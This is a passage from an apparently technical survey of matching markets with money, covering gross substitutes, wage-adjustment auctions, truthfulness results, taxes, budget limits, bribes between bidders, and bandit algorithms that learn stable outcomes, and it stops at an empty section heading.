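Suppose one firm values two workers at 10 together but at nothing separately, because the job takes two people. Another firm values either worker at 6 and wants only one. The workers have no costs. The best matching gives both workers to the first firm, but each must then earn at least 6, or the second firm would hire one of them. The first firm would have to pay at least 12 in total but will pay at most 10, so no wages make this matching stable.

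If the second firm hires one worker instead, the other worker has no job and would work for almost nothing. The first firm could then outbid the second for its worker, hire the unemployed one cheaply, and spend less than 10 in total. So no wages clear this market, and no outcome is stable.

Kelso and Crawford excluded such cases with a condition on each firm's demand. Workers are gross substitutes for a firm if, when one worker's wage rises, the firm still wants the other workers it wanted before. The first firm violates this condition because it wants both workers at wages of 4 each, but neither if one wage rises to 7. A firm that fills a fixed number of vacancies and values a group of workers at the sum of their individual values, as in the first example, satisfies the condition. If one of its workers becomes too expensive, it looks for a replacement and keeps the rest.

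Diminishing returns are not enough. In another of Kelso and Crawford's examples, a firm values each of two workers at 4 and the pair at 7.5, while a third worker is worth 4.25 alone and 7 together with either of the others. All three together are worth 9. With these values, a worker never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one. At wages of 3 each, the firm hires the first two and makes a profit of 1.5. If the first worker's wage rises to 3.5, the firm would earn 1 from that pair but 1.25 from the third worker alone, so it hires only the third and drops the second, whose wage has not changed. *A Note on Kelso and Crawford's Gross Substitutes Condition* proves that the exact requirement is a stronger, discrete form of concavity.

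### The salary-adjustment process

Kelso and Crawford reach a stable outcome with a version of deferred acceptance in which firms make the offers and wages rise in small steps:

1. Each firm starts with a low wage for every worker and offers jobs to its favourite group at those wages.
2. Each worker holds the best offer and rejects the others.
3. If a worker rejects a firm, that firm's wage for the worker rises by one unit. The firm then makes offers to its favourite group at the new wages, which include the offers that workers already hold.

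The process stops when nobody rejects an offer. Under gross substitutes, a firm never wants to withdraw an offer that a worker is holding, because it has raised its offers only to workers who rejected it. Any worker a firm would still like to hire at a lower wage has already turned down that wage for something better. The final outcome is therefore stable and, up to the size of the wage steps, the best stable outcome for every firm. In the three-worker example, the wages end up within one unit of 3, 2 and 0.

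The process breaks down when the first firm needs two workers. The second firm keeps bidding for whichever worker is cheaper, until each costs about 5. The first firm then no longer wants either, but one of them has already rejected the second firm's offer in favor of the first firm's.

Workers can also make the offers. They start by asking for high wages. When a firm rejects a worker, the worker asks that firm for one unit less. Under gross substitutes, this process leads to the stable outcome that every worker likes best.

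### Why workers can be truthful

Kelso and Crawford assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A platform that has to ask for preferences can make truthful reporting optimal for every worker by choosing the worker-optimal outcome. Jagadeesan, Kominers and Rheingans-Yoo (2018), in *Strategy-proofness of worker-optimal matching with continuously transferable utility*, proved this directly using a lone wolf theorem. The theorem extends Demange and Gale's result for one-to-one markets, which says that an agent who is unmatched in one equilibrium gains nothing in any other. Matching theorists already knew a similar result for markets without money, which implies that a rural hospital with an empty post cannot fill it by switching to a different stable matching.

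With money, the theorem holds because, as in the assignment game, every list of equilibrium wages forms an equilibrium with every best matching. Suppose a worker has no job in one equilibrium. Combining that equilibrium's matching with the wages from any other equilibrium also gives an equilibrium, so having no job is one of the worker's favourite options at those wages. The worker therefore gets no more than zero from any job at those wages. This step does not need gross substitutes.

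Now suppose that an honest worker gets 4 in the worker-optimal outcome and could get 6 by lying. Consider two other reports:

1. The worker reports honestly but adds 5 to the cost of every job. No equilibrium for this report can include the worker, because it would leave the worker with at least 5 and would also be an equilibrium for the honest report, where the most the worker can get is 4.
2. The worker makes the same report but also refuses every firm except the one that the lie led to. An equilibrium from the first step is still an equilibrium, because a worker who preferred no job still does when there are fewer jobs to choose from.
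3. The outcome of the lie is also an equilibrium for this second report. The worker gets 6 from the only acceptable firm, which is 1 more than the report demands.

The same report would then have one equilibrium in which the worker has no job and another in which the worker appears to gain 1. The lone wolf theorem rules this out, so the worker cannot have benefited from the lie.

In the example with three workers, each worker's highest wage again equals the amount that worker adds to the best total. Without the first worker, the best total falls from 18 to 10, so this worker's highest wage is 8. The other two add 6 and 4.

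The theorem assumes that firms know what each worker is worth to them. Li (2026), in *Lone Wolves and Lattices in Bayesian Matching with Transfers*, studies one-to-one markets in which only the workers know this, though a firm learns something from the wage a worker would accept. In Li's counterexample, two firms compete for one worker, who may be one of two types. Whichever firm employs the worker, the other can make a low offer that attracts only the type it does not want, or a higher offer that attracts both types but costs too much. Either firm can therefore end up employing the worker at a profit. The theorem holds again for firms if all types of a worker compare firms in the same way. Peralta (2025), in *Lone wolves just got lonelier*, uses a different definition of stability and finds that the same agents stay unmatched in every stable outcome even though one side has private information.

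### Why gross substitutes is necessary

The proof of truthfulness assumes that one outcome is best for all workers. Without gross substitutes, such an outcome may not exist even if equilibria do. Suppose a single firm values two workers at 1 together and at nothing singly, and neither worker has any cost of working. Any wages that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, but only one worker can get the full 1. If a rule pays each worker 0.5, either can gain by claiming a cost of 0.9. Hiring both still appears to create a surplus of 0.1, so the firm hires them and pays that worker at least 0.9.

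Bando, Imamura and Kazumura, in *Strategy-proofness and competitive equilibrium with transferable utility*, proved that if even one firm violates gross substitutes, no rule that always picks a competitive equilibrium is truthful for workers, whatever the other firms are like. They assume that wages can take any value, payoffs are linear in money, and workers can have any values for jobs. The proof shows that every violation contains one of two patterns: a pair of workers worth more together than separately, or a trio like the one in Kelso and Crawford's example. In both cases, no equilibrium is best for all the workers, so some worker gets less than in another equilibrium. That worker can ask for more and, by the lone wolf theorem, will still have a job.

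If workers can place any value on jobs, a worker may like a job enough to pay for it. This is odd in a labour market, but Bando and colleagues show that the result also holds if no worker likes working and an extra worker never lowers a firm's value.

Gross substitutes is less essential for the existence of an equilibrium. Gul and Stacchetti showed that if one firm violates it, adding certain firms that satisfy it produces a market with no equilibrium. A particular market may still have one, and a market with a single firm always does, since the firm can hire the best group and pay each member his or her cost. Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang found in 2006 that equilibria also exist if every firm divides the workers into the same two groups, say doctors and nurses, and regards workers as substitutes within a group and as complements across groups. That condition fails in the market without an equilibrium,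 where one firm saw the two workers as complements and the other saw them as substitutes. A platform for doctors and nurses can therefore always find equilibrium wages, but it cannot make truthful reporting the best choice for every worker.

The necessity result depends on small details of the model. If wages must be whole numbers, a platform can pay one member of the indispensable pair 1 and the other nothing. The unpaid worker would have to claim a cost of at least 1 to get any money, and the platform could then leave that worker out without losing surplus. Bando and colleagues give a similar exception for a firm whose payoff is not linear in money.

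Schlegel's *Virtual Demand and Stable Mechanisms* drops the assumption that firms maximise profit, since employers such as nonprofit hospitals and the branches of the American military may not. Salaries come from a fixed scale, and workers need only prefer a higher salary to a lower one at the same firm. In this setting, only the descending process can be both stable and truthful for workers. It has both properties if firms' demand satisfies gross substitutes and each firm hires at least as many workers when wages fall, and also for some other kinds of demand that lead the process to the same result. If firms do maximise profits that are linear in money, it has both properties exactly when demand satisfies gross substitutes, whether salaries are continuous or in whole units.

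This is consistent with the exception for whole-number wages, because that exception concerns one market with one firm, and Schlegel's result is about the widest class of demands that works for every combination of firms in it. A later paper, *The structure of equilibria in trading networks with frictions* (Schlegel, 2022), extends the common best outcome and the protection against coordinated lies to networks where money does not transfer payoff one for one.

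### Why firms can still gain by lying

Choosing the lowest equilibrium wages does not make a firm with several vacancies truthful, even if workers are gross substitutes. Suppose a large firm has two vacancies and values each of two workers at 10, while a small firm has one vacancy and values either worker at 6. The workers have no costs. If the large firm is honest, it hires both, and each must earn 6 to turn down the small firm. If it claims to need only one worker, each firm hires one, and nobody competes for either of them:

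| Large firm's report | Lowest wage | Large firm's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vacancies | 6 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 20 |
| One vacancy | 0 | 10 | 16 |

Economists call this demand reduction. The firm gives up a worker who would bring in 10 so it can pay less for the other one.

Unlike a buyer in the assignment game, the large firm pays more than the harm it does to the others. By hiring both workers, it deprives the small firm of a gain of 6, but it pays each worker 6. Its VCG payment would be 6 in total. If a platform charged this amount and split it equally between the workers, each would get 3, and the small firm could hire either away by offering more. To keep the large firm truthful and the outcome stable, the platform would have to add at least 6 of its own money.

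A firm can also gain without giving up any workers. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor have an example with a buyer who wants two goods, which works in the same way for a firm with two vacancies:

| | First worker | Second worker | Third worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm with two vacancies | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Value to a rival with one vacancy | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Lowest wage if both firms are honest | 3 | 1 | 0 |
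| Lowest wage if the first firm values the third worker at 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first firm hires the second and third workers whether it reports honestly or exaggerates the third worker's value. When it is honest, it would replace the third worker with the first if the first earned less than 3. The rival therefore has to pay the first worker 3 and keeps only 5, so it would switch to the second worker if she earned less than 1. The first firm's competition for the first worker thus raises what it pays the second. If it exaggerates the third worker's value, it appears to lose interest in the first worker, so the rival pays that worker less and stops competing for the second.

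Sellers with several goods have the opposite incentive, to withhold some of them. In another of Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor's examples, a seller has two identical goods and no costs. One buyer values a good at 3 and the other at 1. Even at the highest equilibrium price, the seller gets only 1 for each good. By claiming a cost of 2.5, the seller sells one good for 2.5 instead.

Atay and colleagues also note that firms may be able to manipulate the outcome that is best for them. But if values simply add up, the limit that Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor found on what a single-good trader can gain by lying holds even if everyone else trades several goods, so only an agent's own number of partners matters. In this section's first example, the second firm has one vacancy and keeps 4 at the lowest wages, exactly what it adds to the market. The first firm adds 11 but keeps only 9.

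### Truthfulness and investment

Workers make many important decisions, such as which skills to learn, before they enter a market. Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015), in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, proved that a rule that always picks the matching with the highest total surplus gives agents the right incentive to invest beforehand if and only if it is truthful. The incentive is right if, for any values of the other agents and any investment costs, the choices that are best for the agent are exactly those that maximize total surplus net of those costs. This holds if the agent reports honestly after investing.

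The running example shows why the two properties go together. Suppose Carl's cost is 8, and training that costs 3 would reduce it to 2. The training would raise the total surplus from 7 to 13, so it is worth paying for.

| | Carl's payoff at cost 8 | Carl's payoff at cost 2 | His return on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium prices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest equilibrium prices | 1 | 7 | 6 |

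Carl gets the whole increase of 6 at the highest prices, so he takes the training, but he gets only 1 at the lowest prices, so he does not. The other 5 equals his earlier gain from reporting a cost of 8 instead of 2. In general, if someone can gain by lying about an improvement, the return from making it and reporting it truthfully is too small.

Together with the necessity result, this implies that a competitive rule can give all workers the right incentive to invest only if every firm's demand satisfies gross substitutes. Hatfield and colleagues show that a rule that is nearly truthful and nearly efficient gives nearly the right incentives, and that this covers double auctions and single-price auctions in large markets. Their result holds the other agents' values fixed while one agent chooses, so it does not rule out two future partners each waiting for the other to invest first.

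The distortion can be severe for firms with several vacancies. Suppose the large firm that competed with the small one starts with room for only one worker. A second workstation would raise the total surplus from 16 to 20. But at the lowest equilibrium wages, the firm's profit would fall from 10 to 8, so it would turn down the workstation even if it were free.

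## What if agents face budget limits, taxes or bribes?

The results so far assume that partners can pay each other any amount, that the recipient keeps all of it, and that no money passes between rivals. In practice, buyers have limited budgets, governments tax wages, and bidders sometimes pay each other to bid low.

### Payments that lose value on the way

Utility is imperfectly transferable when a payment costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient. Taxes cause this, and Dupuy, Galichon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Taxation in Matching Markets* that payments in kind do too. For example, free housing for scholarship students may cost a college more than the students would pay for it.

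Demange and Gale's theorem on the buyer-optimal outcome also applies under a proportional tax below 100%, because a buyer who pays enough can leave a seller with any given sum after tax. Stable outcomes still exist, all buyers prefer the same one, and if a platform chooses it, no buyer can gain by misreporting. Demange and Gale also show that if another seller enters, no buyer does worse in the buyer-optimal outcome and no existing seller does better.

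Schlegel's results imply that most of this also holds for firms that hire several workers, if they treat workers as substitutes and never hire fewer when wages fall. The first condition implies the second when payoffs are linear in money, but not in general.

However, a stable matching may no longer maximize total surplus. Suppose a worker would produce 100 at one firm and 60 at another, but would need 20 in after-tax pay to make up for disliking the first job. Without a tax, the first firm hires the worker and creates a surplus of 80. With a 60% tax on wages, the first firm can offer the worker a net benefit of at most 40 − 20 = 20, while the second can offer 24. The worker therefore joins the second firm for a wage between 50 and 60, and the first firm cannot profitably offer enough to change that. Total surplus, including tax revenue, falls to 60. Because the tax takes more from a large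 payment than from a small one, a productive firm finds it harder to compensate workers for an unpleasant job.

If money flows only from buyers to sellers, a proportional tax affects the matching just as higher costs would. A seller who keeps half of the price needs twice as much to cover a given cost. The stable matchings are then the best ones for these inflated costs:

| Tax | Lowest price Carl accepts | Lowest price Dora accepts | Stable matching | Total surplus, including tax |
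|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | Ann with Carl, Bob with Dora | 13 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | Ann with Carl, Bob with Dora | 13 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | Ann with Dora | 6 |

At 80%, Ann would have to pay Carl everything his service is worth to her. She outbids Bob for Dora instead, at a price between 6 and 7, and Carl sells nothing.

A higher tax moves the inflated costs further from the true ones. Dupuy and colleagues prove that it can never increase the total surplus in a market where nobody works without pay. It can do so if money flows in both directions. In their example, a firm can take an intern, who gains 200 from the placement but produces nothing, or an employee, who produces 100 and needs 8 to accept the job. The intern can pay the firm, and the tax applies to that payment too:

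| Tax | Most the firm can gain from the intern | Most the firm can gain from the employee | Firm takes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 92 | Intern | 200 |
| 80% | 40 | 60 | Employee | 92 |
| 95% | 10 | −60 | Intern | 200 |

At a tax rate of 80%, the tax reduces the intern's payment so much that the firm prefers the employee. At 95%, the firm would have to pay the employee 160 for the employee to keep 8 after tax, so it prefers the intern again. The efficient match, between the firm and the intern, is unstable at any rate between 60% and 90%.

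This kind of loss is hard to see in labour statistics, because the same people may work the same hours but in the wrong jobs. Dupuy and colleagues estimated how American college football teams and head coaches valued one another in 2013, when coaches earned about $1.8 million a year on average. They then simulated other tax rates and found that standard formulas, which do not account for who works where, misjudge the loss.

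A large payment can also change how much a buyer minds paying more, so that payoffs are not linear in money. The choice of prices can then affect the matching as well as the division of the surplus. *Serial Vickrey Mechanism* (Zhou and Serizawa, 2020) gives an example in which three buyers compete for two goods, A and B. At the lowest equilibrium prices, 2 for A and 2.5 for B, the first buyer gets B and the second gets A. Prices of 4 for both goods are also an equilibrium, but then the first buyer gets A and the second gets B. In the assignment game, where payoffs are linear in money, every set of equilibrium prices is compatible with every matching that maximizes total surplus.

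VCG formulas cannot find the lowest equilibrium prices here, and auctions that raise prices in fixed steps can miss them by a wide margin. Zhou and Serizawa instead introduce the goods one at a time. The first good sells in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the runner-up's bid. Each time a good is added, buyers report the price at which another good would be as attractive as what they have now. These answers are enough to find the new lowest equilibrium prices in finitely many steps. If the previous stage used true preferences, answering honestly is a dominant strategy, and no buyer does worse when a good is added.

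### Buyers who run out of money

Buyers who can borrow at a steeply rising interest rate still fit Demange and Gale's model, because their payoffs fall smoothly as the price rises. Buyers with a fixed budget do not, because someone with exactly 5 to spend may gain a lot at a price of 5 but cannot trade at 5.01.

Suppose that Carl is the only seller and that Ann and Bob, who value his service at 10 and 8, have 5 each. Below 5, whichever buyer was left out would offer Carl more, so any stable price is exactly 5. At that price, Carl can sell to either of them, and both outcomes are stable. Selling to Ann creates a surplus of 8 and selling to Bob creates 6. Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl (2022), in *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers*, use a similar example to show how much a budget limit changes:

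- Neither outcome is a competitive equilibrium, because the buyer who gets nothing still wants to buy at a price of 5. Above 5, neither can pay.
- There is no buyer-optimal outcome, since Ann prefers one outcome and Bob the other.
- Ann's VCG payment would be 8, which she does not have.

If Ann had only 4 and Bob still had 5, Bob would buy from Carl in every stable outcome, and the total surplus would be 2 below its maximum.

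Even if the platform knows both buyers' values, no stable rule can make them honest about their budgets. Suppose a rule is stable and truthful, and it lets Ann buy when both buyers have 5. If Bob had 6, he would outbid Ann and pay between 5 and 6. He could also win by claiming to have just over 5, and he would then pay no more than that, so a truthful rule must charge him exactly 5. But then a Bob who really has 5 can claim to have 6, win, and pay the 5 he has. He gains 8 − 5 = 3 instead of nothing. If the rule favours Bob when the budgets are equal, Ann can use the same lie.

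Batziou and colleagues prove that no rule for assignment markets with budget limits can always be both stable and truthful for buyers. Their proof uses three buyers, each with a budget of 1, who value each of two goods at 10. One buyer must go without a good, but can claim to have a budget of 2. Any stable outcome then gives that buyer a good. One of the other buyers gets the second good at a price of 1, so the liar also pays 1, because at any higher price he or she would prefer the second good. The lie raises the liar's payoff from 0 to 9.

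The problem arises when several buyers reach their limits at the same moment. Gagan Aggarwal and colleagues showed in 2009 that an auction can be stable, truthful and best for every buyer if this never happens. This condition, called general position, rules out any two buyers with equal budgets. Platforms can rarely count on it, because buyers often have similar budgets and no fast algorithm can check whether a set of reports meets the condition.

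When budgets do coincide, a platform can still find a stable outcome if buyers answer honestly. Batziou and colleagues adapt the exact auction of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor. The auctioneer raises the prices of overdemanded goods as before. If an increase prices out a buyer who was competing for one of these goods, the auctioneer undoes it, bars that buyer from the good and continues. Sometimes the auctioneer has to choose whom to bar:

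| | Value of A | Value of B | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Second buyer | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Third buyer | 5 | 3 | 10 |

When the prices reach 3 for A and 1 for B, the first two buyers have both reached their limits, and the third would take either good. If the auctioneer bars the first buyer from A, the third buyer gets A, the second gets B, and the total value is 16. If the auctioneer bars the second buyer from B, the total is 13. Both outcomes are stable at these prices.

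Some sequence of choices by the auctioneer always leads to the stable outcome with the highest total value. But finding that outcome is NP-complete, even for a platform that knows every value and budget, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in all large markets. Without budget limits, standard algorithms solve the problem easily. If the auctioneer never had more than one buyer to choose from, the outcome is the stable one with the highest total value. The auctioneer can easily check whether this condition held after the auction, but cannot know beforehand whether it will.

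The theorem allows rules that are truthful but not stable. For example, a platform could always let Ann buy from Carl at a fixed price of 3 if she wants to. Neither buyer could gain by lying, but Bob would offer Carl more, so the platform would have to prevent private deals.

### Bidders who pay each other

Demange and Gale's theorem on coordinated lies assumes that buyers cannot pay each other, and they use an ordinary auction to show why the theorem needs this assumption. Carl is the only seller, and Ann pays 8. If Bob claims to value Carl at only 2, the price falls to Carl's cost, 2, and Ann saves 6. She can keep 4 of that and give 2 to Bob, who would otherwise have gained nothing.

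A bribe can also change who buys. Bob could pay Ann 3 to stay away from the auction, then buy from Carl at 2 and keep 8 − 2 − 3 = 3. Ann would get 3 instead of the 2 she earns by bidding honestly. Carl would lose 6, and the total surplus would fall from 8 to 6.

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if nobody can gain by lying alone and nobody can pay one other person to lie so that both gain. This is weaker than protection against all collusion, because it covers only deals between two people in which one of them lies. Even so, if payoffs are linear in money and agents' possible preferences are varied enough, the only bribe-proof rules are constant, so a platform would have to pair the same people on the same terms whatever they reported.

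The argument is easiest to follow when there are finitely many possible matchings:

1. Suppose Bob's value changes gradually until the rule switches to a different outcome. An honest Bob must be indifferent between the two outcomes at the point where the rule switches, or he could gain by lying nearby.
2. If Ann prefers one of these outcomes, she can pay Bob a little to report whatever produces it. Bob loses nothing by the lie, so both gain. A bribe-proof rule must therefore leave Ann indifferent too.
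3. Bob's preferences can move from any starting point to any other in this way, so his report can never affect Ann's payoff. The same is true for every other pair of agents.
4. The rule must then always give each agent his or her favourite among all the outcomes it can produce. If preferences can vary enough, agents will sometimes disagree about which is best, so there can be only one outcome.

The auction fails at the third step, because Ann's price depends directly on Bob's bid.

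Schummer shows that the theorem still holds if only part of the bribe reaches the person who lies. It also holds if the platform can run a deficit. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reached the same conclusion with weaker assumptions about which preferences are possible.

A rule that responds to reports can withstand bribes if agents' interests barely conflict. In one of Schummer's examples, two people in neighbouring offices each have an air conditioner, and noise from the first person's machine always costs the second person 1 when it is on. The rule lets each person decide whether to switch on their own machine, and the first pays the second 1 for using the noisy one. This payment exactly covers the harm, so neither person cares what the other decides or has a reason to offer a bribe. In a matching market where Ann and Bob both want Carl, by contrast, the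 harm that one does to the other depends on private values.

Schummer's condition is also demanding because it requires a rule to withstand bribes between people who trust each other and know each other's preferences. If Ann does not know other people's values, someone who values Carl at only 1 could claim to be a serious rival, collect the bribe, and then report what he would have reported anyway. For decisions between two outcomes, Jacques Crémer found in 1996 that some VCG rules are safe from collusion by pairs who do not know each other's preferences. He counted a collusive scheme as workable only if neither partner could gain by lying to the other. Even then, groups of three can manipulate all VCG rules, but two members can always cheat the third.

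This protection is limited. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* shows that simple bribes can lead to collusion and inefficient sales in a second-price auction even when the bidders do not know each other's values. As with collusion between a buyer and a seller, the platform cannot solve the problem by choosing better payments, but it can make bribes harder to arrange, for example by hiding the bidders' identities from each other.

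### Money that exists only inside an algorithm

Imperfect transfers can also help in markets without real payments. Kawase and Sato (2026), in *A Weakly Group Strategy-Proof and Pareto-Stable Matching Mechanism with Two-Sided Indifferences*, use imaginary payments to match workers and firms whose preferences contain ties.

Clearinghouses usually break ties at random and then run deferred acceptance with the workers proposing. This keeps workers honest but can miss free improvements. Suppose firm A has two tasks and the following values for three workers:

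| | First worker | Second worker | Third worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in firm A's first task | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Value in firm A's second task | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Firm B has one job, likes the first two workers equally, and does not want the third. The first two workers like both firms equally, and the third prefers B to A. If the tie-break sends the first worker to A and the second to B, firm A gets the first and third workers, worth 1 + 5 = 6. Swapping the first two workers would raise that total to 3 + 5 = 8 and leave everyone else just as well off.

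Kawase and Sato want a matching that is Pareto-stable, meaning that it is stable and that no other matching makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. They imagine a market in which firms pay workers, but the same payment is worth far more to a worker if it comes from a firm the worker ranks higher:

*worker's payoff = payment × λʳ,*

where *r* is the number of options the worker likes less than this firm, including having no job, and *λ* is more than twice the largest payment any firm could make in equilibrium. If *λ* is 100, for example, a payment of 1 from a firm with *r* = 2 is worth 10,000, while a payment of 49 from a firm with *r* = 1 is worth only 4,900. Firms therefore cannot use money to overcome a worker's ranking, as they could with ordinary wages. Money matters only when the worker is indifferent between firms.

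Firms' preferences must be representable by values that satisfy gross substitutes, and Kawase and Sato multiply these values by a large number. If a firm and some workers all preferred to be matched with each other, each new worker would accept a payment below 1, and the firm's gain would exceed the total payments. In equilibrium, the firm would already have hired them, so every equilibrium matching is stable.

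Schlegel's results imply that this market has an equilibrium that is best for all workers, and that if the platform chooses this equilibrium, no group of workers can all gain by misreporting. The same is true in the real market. In this equilibrium, every employed worker receives an imaginary payment of at least 1. If a group could misreport so that every member got a better firm, each member would also get a higher imaginary payoff, which Schlegel's theorem rules out.

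The platform never has to compute the payments, because a version of deferred acceptance finds the same matching. In each round, workers without a job move down to their next group of equally good firms. The firms, and then the workers, choose in a fixed order among the matchings that are still possible. A worker with a job may move to another firm they like equally well. In the example, firm A first takes the first two workers, and B prefers an empty post to the third. When the third worker becomes available to A, A keeps the second worker and takes the third, and the first moves to B.

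Domaniç, Lam and Plaxton used a similar imaginary market for one-to-one matching, building on Demange and Gale's model. Kawase and Sato's version also covers firms that care about how workers fit together, but it assumes that firms' preferences are public, so firms need no incentive to report them truthfully. It also doesn't prevent groups from lying in ways that help some members and leave the others no worse off. No Pareto-stable rule can prevent all such lies, even in one-to-one markets without ties.

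## What if the platform must learn what agents want?

Ann can report that Carl is worth 10 to her only if she knows it. A client who has never hired a particular decorator may have only a vague idea of what that decorator is worth to them, and few platforms ask users for a full list of values. Instead, platforms match people repeatedly, set or suggest payments, and collect ratings and other signs of how each match went. Jagadeesan and colleagues studied how a platform can find stable outcomes in the assignment game from this kind of evidence.

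In their model, some buyers and sellers arrive in each round. The platform chooses a matching and the payments between partners, then sees a noisy measurement of what the match was worth to each matched agent. It learns nothing directly about pairs it did not match.

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown average payouts learns about a machine only by playing it, and has to divide the plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might be better. Regret is the gambler's total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best machine from the start. If regret grows like √*T* over *T* rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√*T*, so it is a tenth as large after a million rounds as after 10,000.

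### Measuring the distance from a stable outcome

How to measure a platform's shortfall is less obvious. Earlier bandit research on matching added up the surplus that the platform's matchings lose relative to a stable matching, which has the highest total surplus. This measure ignores prices, because payments between partners cancel out in the total. Suppose the platform finds the best matching in the running example but charges 9 for Carl and 1 for Dora. No surplus is lost, yet Ann gets 1 and Dora gets nothing, even though the two could create 6 by trading with each other.

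Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Subset Instability:

*Subset Instability = the largest value, over all groups of agents, of (the most surplus the group could create on its own − what its members get now)*

Here the group with the most to gain is Ann and Dora, so the instability is 6 − 1 = 5. Instability is zero exactly when the outcome is stable. It is never less than the lost surplus, because the whole market is one of the groups. A small change in agents' values changes it only slightly, which matters when the platform has to estimate those values.

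Their own example has a customer, Charlene, and two providers, Percy and Quinn:

| | Percy | Quinn |
|---|---|---|
| Charlene's value | 9 | 12 |
| Provider's cost | 5 | 10 |
| Surplus | 4 | 2 |

Charlene should hire Percy, at any price from 5 to 7. Suppose the platform's estimates are wrong and it matches her with Quinn at a price of 11. This match creates a surplus of 2 instead of 4, so the lost surplus is 2. Charlene gets 1 and Percy gets nothing, but together they could create 4, so the instability is 3. The instability exceeds the lost surplus by Quinn's payoff of 1, which Charlene and Percy would ignore if they left to match with each other.

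The platform could stop them from leaving by paying them 3, for example 2 to Charlene and 1 to Percy. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that Subset Instability always equals the minimum stabilising subsidy, the smallest total payment that would make an outcome stable. Let *sₐ* be the subsidy to agent *a*, and let *πₐ* be the agent's payoff without it. The smallest subsidy solves a linear programme:

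*minimise Σ sₐ,*

*subject to sᵢ + sⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ − (πᵢ + πⱼ) for every buyer i and seller j, with sₐ ≥ −πₐ and sₐ ≥ 0 for every agent.*

The first condition removes any gain from trading with a new partner, and the second removes any gain from being alone. The dual programme puts a weight on each of these possible departures and maximises the weighted sum of the gains, with each agent's weights adding up to at most 1. As with the best matching, fractional weights do not help, so each weight can be 0 or 1. The departures with weight 1 then define a group of agents, each with one new partner or none, and the weighted sum is what the group could create minus what it gets now. The maximum of this sum is the Subset Instability, which equals the smallest subsidy by the duality theorem.

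Suppose a rival platform knows everyone's values and passes all payments on to its users. The total instability over all rounds is then the subsidy the first platform would have to pay to keep its users while it learns. Subsidies cannot be negative here. If the platform could also take money from satisfied users, the total would again equal the lost surplus.

### Matching on optimistic estimates

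For each agent and possible partner, the platform keeps an average of past measurements and a range that very probably contains the true value. The width of the range shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the pair has been matched. In each round, MatchUCB, the algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues, treats the top of every range as the true value. It then solves the assignment game's linear programme to find the matching and the dual programme to find the payments.

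Suppose the platform knows everything in the running example except Ann's value for Dora, which it places between 6 and 9. At 9, the top of that range, Ann and Dora would create 8, and Bob and Carl would create 6. This total of 14 beats the 13 from the best matching, so the platform pairs Ann with Dora and Bob with Carl. The measurements then narrow the range around Ann's true value of 7. Once the top of the range falls below 8, the platform switches to the best matching. The platform corrects an overestimate because it tries the pair and sees the result, but it might never try a pair that it underestimated.

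The analysis depends on a simple limit. If every true value lies in its range, the instability in a round is at most the sum of the widths of the matched agents' ranges:

1. The outcome is stable for the optimistic values, so no group could gain by leaving if those values were correct.
2. With the true values, no group could create more on its own than it could with the optimistic ones.
3. Each agent's actual payoff falls short of the platform's figure by at most the width of the range for his or her current partner.

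A group's gain from leaving therefore cannot exceed these shortfalls. Uncertainty about pairs that the platform did not match, however large, does not raise this limit. A round can be very unstable only if the ranges for the matched pairs are wide, and the round helps narrow those ranges.

How fast the platform learns depends on how much agents have in common. The table assumes that the same *N* agents take part in every round, and it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

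| Agents' preferences | Total instability after *T* rounds | Rounds needed to reach a given average instability per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured: every value is separate | *N*√(*NT*) | Grow in proportion to *N* |
| Typed: agents of the same known type are alike, with *K* types | *K*√(*NT*) | Fall as *N* grows |
| Linear: a value is a weighted sum of the partner's *d* known features, with unknown personal weights | *dN*√*T* | Do not depend on *N* |

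If preferences are unstructured, a platform with 50 buyers and 50 sellers must learn about 2,500 pairs separately, and it can test at most 50 in a round. It needs 50 rounds to try each pair once, and twice as many if the market doubles in size. If the sellers belong to a few types, the platform can use a rating for one plumber to learn about all the others, so it learns faster in a bigger market.

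Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that when preferences are unstructured, no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Finding the best matching takes this long even if one ignores prices, so setting the right prices adds almost nothing to the learning time.

In any particular market with a single best matching, the total instability can grow much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of *T*, provided the platform chooses prices that keep the outcome stable when its estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose a customer values a service at 2 and the provider's cost is 1. If the platform slightly overestimates the customer's value, it may set a price just above 2, and the customer would rather not buy. The outcome is then unstable, however small the error.

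That requirement conflicts with truthfulness. The prices that give buyers a reason to report truthfully are the lowest equilibrium prices, which lie at the edge of the stable range. In the running example, Carl's lowest price is 3. If the platform estimates Bob's value for Carl at 7.9 instead of 8, it charges 2.9, and Bob then prefers Carl to Dora.

Agents may tolerate a little instability if leaving the platform takes effort. In a model they describe as stylised, Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the platform can then charge for its service and eventually recover what it spent on learning. If leaving costs each of *N* agents an amount *ε*, the platform starts to make a profit after about *N*/*ε*² rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 agents and *ε* = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds.

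*Learn to Match with No Regret* (Min, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to markets where conditions change from one step to the next and depend partly on the platform's decisions, as in ride-hailing over the course of a day. The algorithm chooses those decisions and the matchings together, and its regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Regret under the equal split

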